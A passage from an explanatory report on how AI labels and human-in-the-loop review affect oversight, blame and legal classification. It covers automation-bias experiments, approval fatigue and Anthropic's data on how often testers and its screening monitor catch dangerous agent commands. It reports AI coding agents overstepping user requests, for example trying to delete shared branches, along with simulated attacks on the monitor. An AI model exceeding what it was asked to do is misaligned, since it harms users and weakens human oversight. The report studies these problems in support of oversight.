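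The mixed results weaken the claim that any mention of a human reassures people, at least when people know what the human does. Sales brochures seldom give that much detail, so someone who reads "human in the loop" in one may well imagine an employee who studies every case. None of these experiments compared the phrase alone with an exact description of the reviewer's work.

Participants' written comments also suggest that oversight can make a process seem more dependable without making it seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues report that, when the bank's process included oversight, participants thought the oversight would ensure reliability. Across all versions, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, such as a person to handle borderline cases or a chance to talk to a bank employee. Others welcomed automation because it was fast or because they thought it removed human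 prejudice.

The belief in reliability is closer to what worries critics, because it is about whether somebody will catch mistakes. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on fairness, since it comes from open-ended comments rather than ratings. Still, participants had only the bank's description, which would have fitted nominal oversight equally well.

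## Do labels change how staff check AI work and whom they blame?

Participants in the loan experiment could only guess how carefully the bank's employee worked. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers directly, testing the label "AI employee", which Stampli uses for its invoice software. They gave managers flawed documents to check and varied what they told the managers about who had written the documents. The label makes a system sound like a person with a job, so the experiment is about overstatement, not euphemism.

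### The same documents from a tool, an AI employee and a person

The researchers, from Boston University and the research arm of the consulting firm BCG, first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31 percent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organization listed AI agents on its organization or workflow chart.

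About a week later, 857 of them did the main task, and 813 remained in the analysis after an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budget documents. Each manager read one of three introductions, chosen at random:

- **AI tool.** The manager had used a generative AI tool to draft the documents.
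- **AI employee.** ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.
- **Human employee.** Alex, a person who reported to the manager, had drafted them.

As with AutonoDrive, the experiment tested a whole presentation, not just a label. In the introductions, the manager had only "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and appeared on the department's organization chart. Someone might reasonably check a system that has been in use for six months less closely than a new one, whatever either is called.

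Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of documents contains 20 errors. A manager who flags 10 passages, 8 of them real errors, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.53. A manager who flags 40 passages, 16 of them real errors, has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.8 and the same F1. An accounts department would probably prefer the second manager, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check, while a missed duplicate bill costs the amount of the bill. Recall is therefore worth looking at separately.

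### No average effect, and a larger one in some companies

Across the whole sample, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The average F1 score was 0.48 when managers thought a tool had written the documents and almost identical when they thought ALEX-3 had. Given the margin of error, the true effect could range from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so a small average decline in care is possible but a large one is unlikely.

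The label did seem to matter to managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome | All managers, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Managers in org-chart firms, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | almost none | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Planted errors caught | 41% | almost none | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for a further review that could cost them | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
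| Responsibility the manager accepted | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

In these firms, F1 fell by about 16 percent. It did not fall when managers thought a human employee had written the documents, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the decline.

Wiles and colleagues think the label changes behaviour only where people find it credible. Managers may treat the draft as somebody else's work if their company's organizational chart already includes AI agents, but otherwise "AI employee" is just a phrase in an experiment. One manager described this attitude to AI mistakes in an interview: "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

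Managers missed, on average, more than half of the errors in the documents they reviewed, whatever they believed about the author. The time limit probably contributed to these misses, but they are a much bigger problem than the one the label caused.

### How the null result disappeared from the news

Much of the publicity for this experiment presents the subgroup result as if it applied to everyone. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, wrote that people caught 18 percent fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee", without mentioning that the average effect was close to zero. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) attributes the same 18 percent and the 9- and 8-point shifts in responsibility to a study of more than 1,200 managers, but those shifts match the subgroup's results in the March draft. A short summary by Kropp, Bedard and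 colleagues, who worked on the experiment, also leaves out the null result.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, added that participants assigned an AI employee were more worried about being replaced, but in the draft, the label had no significant effect on managers' worries about job security. In the survey, managers whose leaders called AI a teammate did worry more, but that is a correlation, and such companies may give staff other reasons to worry.

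Other accounts are more careful. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that the overall differences were statistically insignificant before describing the subgroup. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* opens with a sweeping claim about managers but later says that a job title "barely" changed anything for most of them.

### Is the org-chart result reliable?

Researchers who find no average effect can often find an effect in some subgroup by chance, so it matters whether they chose the subgroup in advance. The team registered the experiment three days before the main task began. The public entry (Bedard, 2026, in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) lists the three introductions, the main outcomes and a planned sample of about 790, but doesn't mention organization charts. The full analysis plan is available only on request, so the public record doesn't show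 whether the team planned this comparison or noticed it afterwards.

The subgroup is also small. If 23 percent of the 813 managers came from org-chart firms, as in the survey, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each introduction. The label's effect on further reviews differed between the two kinds of firm at the 1 percent significance level, and its effect on F1 differed at the 5 percent level. The differences in responsibility reached only the 10 percent level, which most researchers would regard as suggestive. The evidence that the label shifts blame is therefore weaker than the evidence that it affects checking.

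Companies also weren't randomly assigned to put AI on their charts. Those that had were larger, and their respondents were more often middle managers than executives. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size could account for the result, and found that none produced the same pattern. But in companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the label increased the AI's share of responsibility by between 5 and 6 points, even though AI agents appear on charts more often in large companies. That may also be a chance finding, but it suggests that credibility on an organization chart doesn't fully explain blame.

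An appendix compares the AI employee with the human employee and reports the same interaction with org-chart firms. This adds less support than it seems to, because it is the main regression with a different baseline and so gives identical estimates.

The draft is dated 13 March 2026 and marked "preliminary" on its first page. HCAMag describes a version published in July with a slightly different subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. The main finding was the same, with error detection still about 16 percent lower in the org-chart group. But both versions use the same data, so the second does not replicate the first. An independent experiment with the org-chart group specified in advance would be far more convincing.

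### Passing the buck or knowing when to ask

The increase in requests for further review has the strongest statistical support of the subgroup's results, and it can be interpreted more charitably than it usually is. Matthew Kropp of BCG told Rogelberg that it meant "people sort of passing the buck", and Emma Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road".

Nearly everyone wanted a second review when it was free, so the researchers tied requests to reward tickets. Managers gained three tickets if they asked for help after catching fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they asked after catching more than half. Managers in org-chart firms caught only 37 percent of errors even with the "AI tool" introduction, so most of them stood to gain by asking.

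Under the "AI employee" label, these managers' requests for a second review also matched their own performance better. The share who asked after reviewing poorly or declined after reviewing well rose by about 17 percentage points. Some may have known they had checked less carefully. Asking for a second review still makes more work for somebody else, but it is less dangerous than confidently approving a bad document. The experiment doesn't show whether a second reviewer would have caught what the first one missed.

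### Grammar and the blame for "Dr. AI"

Grammar, like a label, can make software sound like a responsible party, as in "the agent approved the payment". Experiments on accidents between people show that such grammatical choices can affect blame. In one, participants blamed a diner more, and held her liable for more money, when they read "she toppled the candle" than when they read "the candle toppled". Another team has since replicated the result.

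In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave students at the University of South Carolina a short story about "Dr. AI", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. The story had two versions, which described the same events. In one, the AI was the grammatical subject that performed the actions, much as in "Scan AI saved many lives". In the other, it was an instrument, much as in "doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI".

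The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on separate scales from 1 to 100. Average ratings did not differ between the two versions. Overall, students held the company most responsible, at 70, followed by the AI at 49 and the patients at 43.

Petersen and Almor argued that averages represented the answers poorly because they clustered at points such as 0, 50 and 100. They used a statistical model suited to such data and found that the effect of the wording on the AI's responsibility rating depended on students' experience (p = .032). Students who said they knew little about AI held it more responsible when it was the grammatical subject, but more experienced students did not.

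There are several reasons to treat this as a lead and not an established effect:

- The analysis covered 122 students, after the researchers excluded 35 who didn't finish or couldn't recall the story's key details.
- "More experienced" meant above an average of about 20 out of 100, so many of these students were still near-beginners.
- The researchers had not calculated in advance how many participants they needed. They justified stopping at 122 by showing that the estimated effect had barely moved over the last 15, but 15 people can't move an estimate based on more than 100 very far.

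Critics of corporate language would care more about the result for the company. Petersen and Almor report that students held the company less responsible when the AI was the grammatical subject, and that this effect was stronger among more experienced students. The published coefficients don't fit that description well, because the effect of the wording and its interaction with experience have opposite signs. That would normally mean the effect weakens or reverses as experience increases.

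The findings on experience also differ between students and managers. Wording mattered most to the students who knew least about AI, while "AI employee" mattered most to managers whose companies had gone furthest in adopting AI agents. Both findings can be true, because using software is different from working in a company that gives it a job title. Daily use of AI made no significant difference to how managers responded to the label. The studies together don't give a simple rule for who is vulnerable to this kind of wording.

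### An AI with a dog and a favourite film

Describing an AI as a person in more detail has a clearer effect on how much people blame it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo) reports three studies using stories based on real incidents, with data from early 2022. In the first, 180 people divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one, though this was only a correlation.

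In the second study, some of the 163 participants read about "Tay", an AI that gave high-status people priority for Covid-19 vaccines. The description presented Tay as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, owned a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Participants blamed the AI more with this description than without it, but they did not blame the company, the programmer or the government significantly less. They rated each on a separate scale, so blaming the AI more did not require blaming the others less.

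In the third study, with 101 participants, the shares of blame again had to add up to 100 percent. A guitar-playing AI called Tony, which had shown violent videos to a small child, got a larger share than an unnamed one, and the company got a smaller share. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed tests would raise the p-values from .04 and .045 to about .09, so neither result would be significant.

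The company's share of the blame fell only when blame was a fixed sum. The managers reviewing ALEX-3's documents also had a fixed sum, 100 points to divide among themselves, their team, the AI and the leadership, so any points they gave to ALEX-3 had to come from someone else. A manager could have felt just as responsible as before and given themselves fewer points only because they thought the AI was responsible too. Separate scales would have shown whether the label "AI employee" makes people feel less responsible or only leads them to hold the AI responsible as well.

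### Teams in which the human gets more of the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people hold a human more responsible for harm when the human's teammate is an AI than when it is another person. In four studies with 1,801 participants, people read about a two-member team at a bank that had done something harmful, such as discriminating against loan applicants. It was unclear which member had caused the problem. Participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI, and the gap appeared even when they imagined themselves as the human. This is evidence against the idea that making AI sound like a colleague leads people to accept less responsibility.

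The researchers attribute this to perceived autonomy. People thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions, so they expected the human to have used theirs. The studies were not preregistered and all involved imagined bank work, but their results were consistent, so chance is a less likely explanation than in Joo's third study.

This doesn't directly contradict the experiment with managers, because the comparisons are different. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while the main result about ALEX-3 comes from comparing an AI employee with an AI tool. When Wiles and colleagues compared ALEX-3 with a human employee, Alex, managers in firms without AI on their charts accepted about 4 points more responsibility for ALEX-3's work than for Alex's. That difference wasn't significant, but it was in the same direction as the bank studies' results. A person may feel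 more responsible for an AI colleague's mistakes than for a human colleague's, and still feel less responsible than if the AI were a tool.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, changed how much autonomy the AI had in the story instead of changing its name. About 160 people read one of three versions in which an AI hacked bank accounts to make money. They rated the AI and its user on separate scales from 0 to 100:

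| What the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The means: the user asked only for money | 50 | 74 |
| Both the goal and the means | 49 | 73 |

Most of the blame moved once the AI chose the means, and letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Many office agents are in the middle row, since an employee sets a task and the agent decides how to do it. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles and found that people saw a human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing, so people consider more than autonomy.

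### Whom would "copilot" lead people to blame?

None of these studies tested "copilot" or any other name that makes an unsupervised system sound supervised. "AI employee" and "copilot" both come from human jobs, but "AI employee" presents the work as somebody else's, while "copilot" presents the user as the pilot. In that respect, "copilot" is closer to the "AI tool" introduction, under which managers in org-chart firms checked more carefully. If the ALEX-3 result applies to "copilot" at all, it gives slightly more support to those who defend the name than to those who criticize it.

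The research on blame gives more support to the critics. People seem to hold a human more responsible when they think the AI had little freedom to act. If "copilot" makes a payment agent sound less autonomous than it is, colleagues may blame its user for payments that the agent chose and released alone. The name would then help create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. "AI employee" might have the reverse effect and give the user an excuse.

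These two predictions are compatible, because a name that makes people feel responsible could lead them to check drafts more carefully and also expose them to unfair blame for actions they never got to review as drafts.

Wiles recommends that every AI agent have a named human owner who answers for its mistakes. One manager told the researchers that people say "Kevin made a mistake" about an AI agent named Kevin, and having a human owner would make it harder for a company to say that. Like any duty to supervise, this one would be fair only if the owner had the means to carry it out.

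Researchers could test how "copilot" affects checking by reusing the planted errors, giving every manager the same facts about the system and varying only its name. Some of the documents would already have gone out without approval. The researchers would also need to follow managers for longer than 20 minutes, since approval fatigue may take weeks to develop.

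## How much does the human in the loop catch?

The managers who checked ALEX-3's documents missed more than half of the planted errors, although finding errors was their only task. People who oversee AI at work usually have another job to do, and the mistakes they look for are much rarer. A buyer who reads "human in the loop" learns that someone is checking, but not how many mistakes that person stops. In the experiments that have measured this, people stopped anywhere from about one in twenty mistakes to well over half, depending mostly on what they saw and how often.

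### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone follows a machine's wrong advice, as when a clerk accepts the wrong account that an invoice agent suggested. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a clerk pays a roofer twice because the agent did not flag the second bill. Errors of omission are harder to avoid because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

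Psychologists studied both kinds in flight simulators in the 1990s. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 student volunteers flew, half with an automated aid and half with only the flight instruments. The students with the aid responded correctly much less often.

The same researchers, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, also found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report, and to follow its directions when other information contradicted them. That is discouraging for the managers who asked for a second review of ALEX-3's work, since two people who rely on the same software may miss the same things. Training people about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission.

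In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley listed workload and the reliability and consistency of the automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. For example, a clerk in an accounts department who has spent hours checking 200 invoices without finding an error can sensibly save time by reading the next 80 faster. This almost never has a bad result, so the clerk gets no warning of reading too fast. The more reliable the software is, the longer the clerk can keep doing this without noticing.

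Alberdi et al. (2009) thought the term "over-reliance" could mislead, because several mechanisms produce these errors and training does not address them all. For example, a reviewer might look closely at what the software highlights and skim the rest without trusting the software any more than before, and a more accurate product name would not correct that habit.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Many of the recent trials involve doctors, because researchers can plant a mistake in a case whose correct diagnosis they know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent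 did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those whose recommendations had no errors. The gap was 14 points after adjustment, and it was probably about twice as large on the cases that contained errors. However, the trial had no group without access to ChatGPT. The physicians with error-free recommendations could get good advice on the same three cases, so part of the gap may reflect how much that advice helped them.

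Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced radiologists gave wrong ratings in most cases where the suggestion was wrong. The error rate in the experiment was probably much higher than a hospital would tolerate.

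People's opinions of AI may have less effect than one would expect on whether they catch its mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. This influenced the treatment decisions of most of the physicians, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. If people follow software regardless of their opinion of it, a name that changes only their opinion will do little to make them check it better.

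*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment, mostly with nurses, that found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice when they classified images. Specialists doing a familiar task may be harder to mislead.

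### When people would have made the same mistake anyway

A reviewer who agrees with a machine's wrong answer may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a test of software that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The physicians saw the software's suggestions in some consultations, and in others it ran in the background without their seeing its output.

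When the software was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis about 56 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent for those who could not see it. The cases were difficult enough to mislead both doctors and software, so most of the apparent deference would probably have occurred without the suggestion. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .09), so the size of any automation bias here is uncertain.

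The assistance also helped physicians, who included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 75 percent of assisted consultations and 62 percent of unassisted ones. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software. The software is a "copilot" in the literal sense, since it advises while the doctor decides, but the experiment did not test whether that name affects anyone.

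AI can improve doctors' overall results while making them worse at catching its mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found both effects among 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions alone, and could revise each answer after seeing the one given by an AI assistant called CORA and the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

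In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer 92 percent of the time when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but only 35 percent of the time when they thought at least one did. The sample is small, and physicians who were already half persuaded may have read the sources more generously. Even so, the result suggests that showing reviewers more of the AI's evidence may not improve oversight. These physicians had also made a preliminary decision before seeing CORA's, a precaution Green suggested for officials.

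Harm can also be rare mostly because the software is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate after seeing an AI prediction in only 0.6 percent of 5,264 observations. But the prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264. By the strictest definition, pathologists adopted a wrong prediction and did worse as a result in 12 observations, or one for every ten mistakes the model made. That is still much better than the result of the mammogram experiment, and it shows that people can sometimes resist bad advice.

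### Approval fatigue

Someone supervising a coding agent may get hundreds of requests in a day, nearly all of them harmless, which can lead to approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing what an agent showed them because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because people may approve requests just to get on with their work.

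Even an alert reviewer can't judge some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often users stopped an agent in time.

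Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on what users do. They approve 97 percent of the tool's permission prompts, compared with 93 percent in Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, so nobody was even nominally approving individual actions in them.

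The 97 percent approval rate is weaker evidence of careless review than it seems. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9 percent. Users who reject 3 percent would then be rejecting many harmless commands, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task. The approval rate doesn't measure how often people notice dangerous commands, so researchers have to plant some and count how many the reviewers catch.

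### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it could do no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

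The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's screening program, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the program blocked 800 commands that a person had approved and that people blocked 6 that the program had allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Program blocked | Program allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
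| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An organization that used both the person and the program, and let either one block a command, would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The program alone would have stopped 89.0 percent, and the person alone 13.6 percent.

The table suggests that people were less likely to block the commands that the program missed. They blocked about 15 percent of the commands that the program also blocked, but only 5 percent (six) of the 116 that it missed. Six commands are too few to be sure of the difference, but there is no sign that people and software made up for each other's weaknesses.

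The testers also did worse as the single session went on. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the program's performance did not change. Approval fatigue would produce this kind of decline.

### Can these figures be trusted?

The setting was artificial, and it is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the result. Testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. A programmer working on a live database would probably do better than 13.6 percent, but a tired one late for a deadline might not.

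The fall from 17 to 5 percent might also reflect differences between people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have been more common among those who saw the command late. Showing each person several planted commands would separate the effect of fatigue from that of haste, although people might become suspicious after the first.

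Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want a good result, since users who answer fewer prompts can leave the agent working for longer. It describes the commands only as "clearly dangerous", and a danger that is clear to a security engineer may not be clear to every tester. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested the screening program separately with simulated attacks. The program's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. The trial is therefore not the only evidence that the program works, but it is the only source of the low figure for people.

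The program did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real behaviour. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone dangerously beyond what an employee had asked for, and the program missed 17 percent of them. Some were in the collection because an employee had caught them and refused permission. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

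Data from real sessions are consistent with the trial but are weaker evidence. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

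These limits seem too small to explain the gap between 14 and 89 percent. It is reasonable to conclude that people who click through prompts in the ordinary way stop few dangerous commands and that a good automated check stops many more. The 13.6 percent catch rate doesn't necessarily apply to human reviewers in general, and careful experts may do better.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, that 10 of them are dangerous, and that a person must approve every one. The catch rates from Anthropic's trial would give these results on average:

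| Who checks | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Person, average over the trial | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Person, early in a session | about 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Screening program | 89.0% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Program and person | 89.6% | 9.0 | 1.0 |

At the average rate of 13.6 percent, the person stops one or two of the ten. If each catch is independent, the chance of stopping none is 0.864 to the tenth power, or about 23 percent. Answering all the requests at five seconds each would take the person almost 14 hours.

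The organization could still truthfully state that a human approved every action the agent took. That statement requires only that someone clicked "approve," although some laws require more. A finance director who expected the person to stop most of the dangerous actions would be badly wrong, and Green feared that this kind of false belief would make officials accept tools they should have rejected.

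The table leaves out the ordinary actions that automated checking blocks by mistake. In Anthropic's earlier test, the program wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, which would be about 40 out of 9,990. Adding the 9 dangerous actions it caught, it would stop about 49 in total. This figure is rough because the rates come from different tests. But a person who reviewed those 49 would have a much easier job than one who reviewed all 10,000, because nearly one in five should be refused. The dangerous action that the program missed would still go ahead without review.

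### Where people catch more

People are much better at catching problems when they can tell what they are approving and when problems are common enough to make checking worthwhile. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Each approval request described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money.

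Participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6 percent of the seven unwanted actions. Much of what they let through was harmless, since 30 of the 34 participants allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. They blocked about two-thirds of the other six. These results can't be compared directly with the 13.6 percent figure, because the session was short, more than a third of the actions were unwanted, and a lounge pass is easier to understand than a shell command. All three conditions help make a reviewer's job possible.

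In one of two other arrangements Yan tested, an AI model let routine actions through and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unwanted actions, but participants approved 46 percent of them. An automated check that refers actions to a person stops an unwanted one only if the person rejects it, whereas Claude Code's screening program blocks the action first.

In the other arrangement, participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that these rules referred to them, so this group blocked less than either of the others. The "never" rules stopped 31 unwanted actions without needing anyone's attention, but participants seldom chose them. Yan had added participants to this group after the initial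 random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least. A company that surveyed its staff about their oversight of an agent could therefore get reassuring answers from people who were stopping very little.

Plans seem to get more scrutiny than single commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. A plan arrives before the work begins, and judging it mostly requires knowing what the user wants, which the user knows better than any screening program. Anthropic found that when its screening program let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean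 up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

The 39 percent is not a catch rate, however, because people may reject a plan when they prefer a different approach, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans to see who noticed. People may also approve a plan whose wording hides a harmful step. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program, and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server as well. A plan with the same wording would have looked reasonable.

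Experienced users may move from approving actions (in the loop) to watching for trouble (on the loop). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's data on deployed agents, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Counting unread approvals would miss this supervision, which works only while someone is watching and the action is slow enough to stop. The document also describes a design in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that can let a person change an action's details before it runs. A reviewer who has to fill in a payment amount has to think about it before approving the payment.

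Doctors who edit automatically transcribed notes are among the most effective reviewers in this research. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that their checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The doctor was at the consultation and remembers what the patient said, and mistakes are so common that looking for them is worthwhile. In simulations, editing a note took four and a half minutes on average. Doctors still found missing information harder to spot than wrong information, as the flight simulator results would suggest.

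Software can also direct a reviewer's attention. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of each recommendation's accuracy. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Because the traffic light was also automated, a wrong green light could mislead a physician just as a wrong recommendation could.

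The staff who approve Payables Agent's drafts are more like these doctors than like Anthropic's testers. They see an amount and a supplier's name instead of a shell command, and may remember what the company ordered. They should be reasonably good at noticing when an $800 bill has become an $8,000 one. A duplicate of the roofer's bill is more likely to get past them, because each copy looks correct by itself.

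## Do labels affect how regulators and courts classify a system?

When software helps decide who gets a loan or a job, the human reviewer's role can determine which laws apply. Several laws impose extra duties when software makes a decision alone or nearly alone, so an organization has an incentive to describe its software as merely supporting a human decision.

Critics of mild labels sometimes conflate the claim that labels change legal outcomes with the claim that they mislead officials about what the software does. The first could be true without the second, because a company that classifies its own product might escape a duty by calling it "decision support" without having to persuade an official of anything.

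To see how the laws differ, suppose a vendor's software scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The recruiter is free to ignore the scores, but she follows them for 97 of every 100 applicants and rarely opens an application with a low score. The vendor sells the product as a "hiring copilot", and the employer says a person makes every decision.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" seems to make these limits easy to avoid, since almost any organization can put an employee at the end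 of the process.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

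This was the "decision support" argument in its purest form, and the court rejected it. The judges took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

- **There must be a decision.** The judges thought this term broad enough to include calculating a score.
- **It must be solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person, so the judges treated this condition as met.
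- **It must significantly affect the person.** The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

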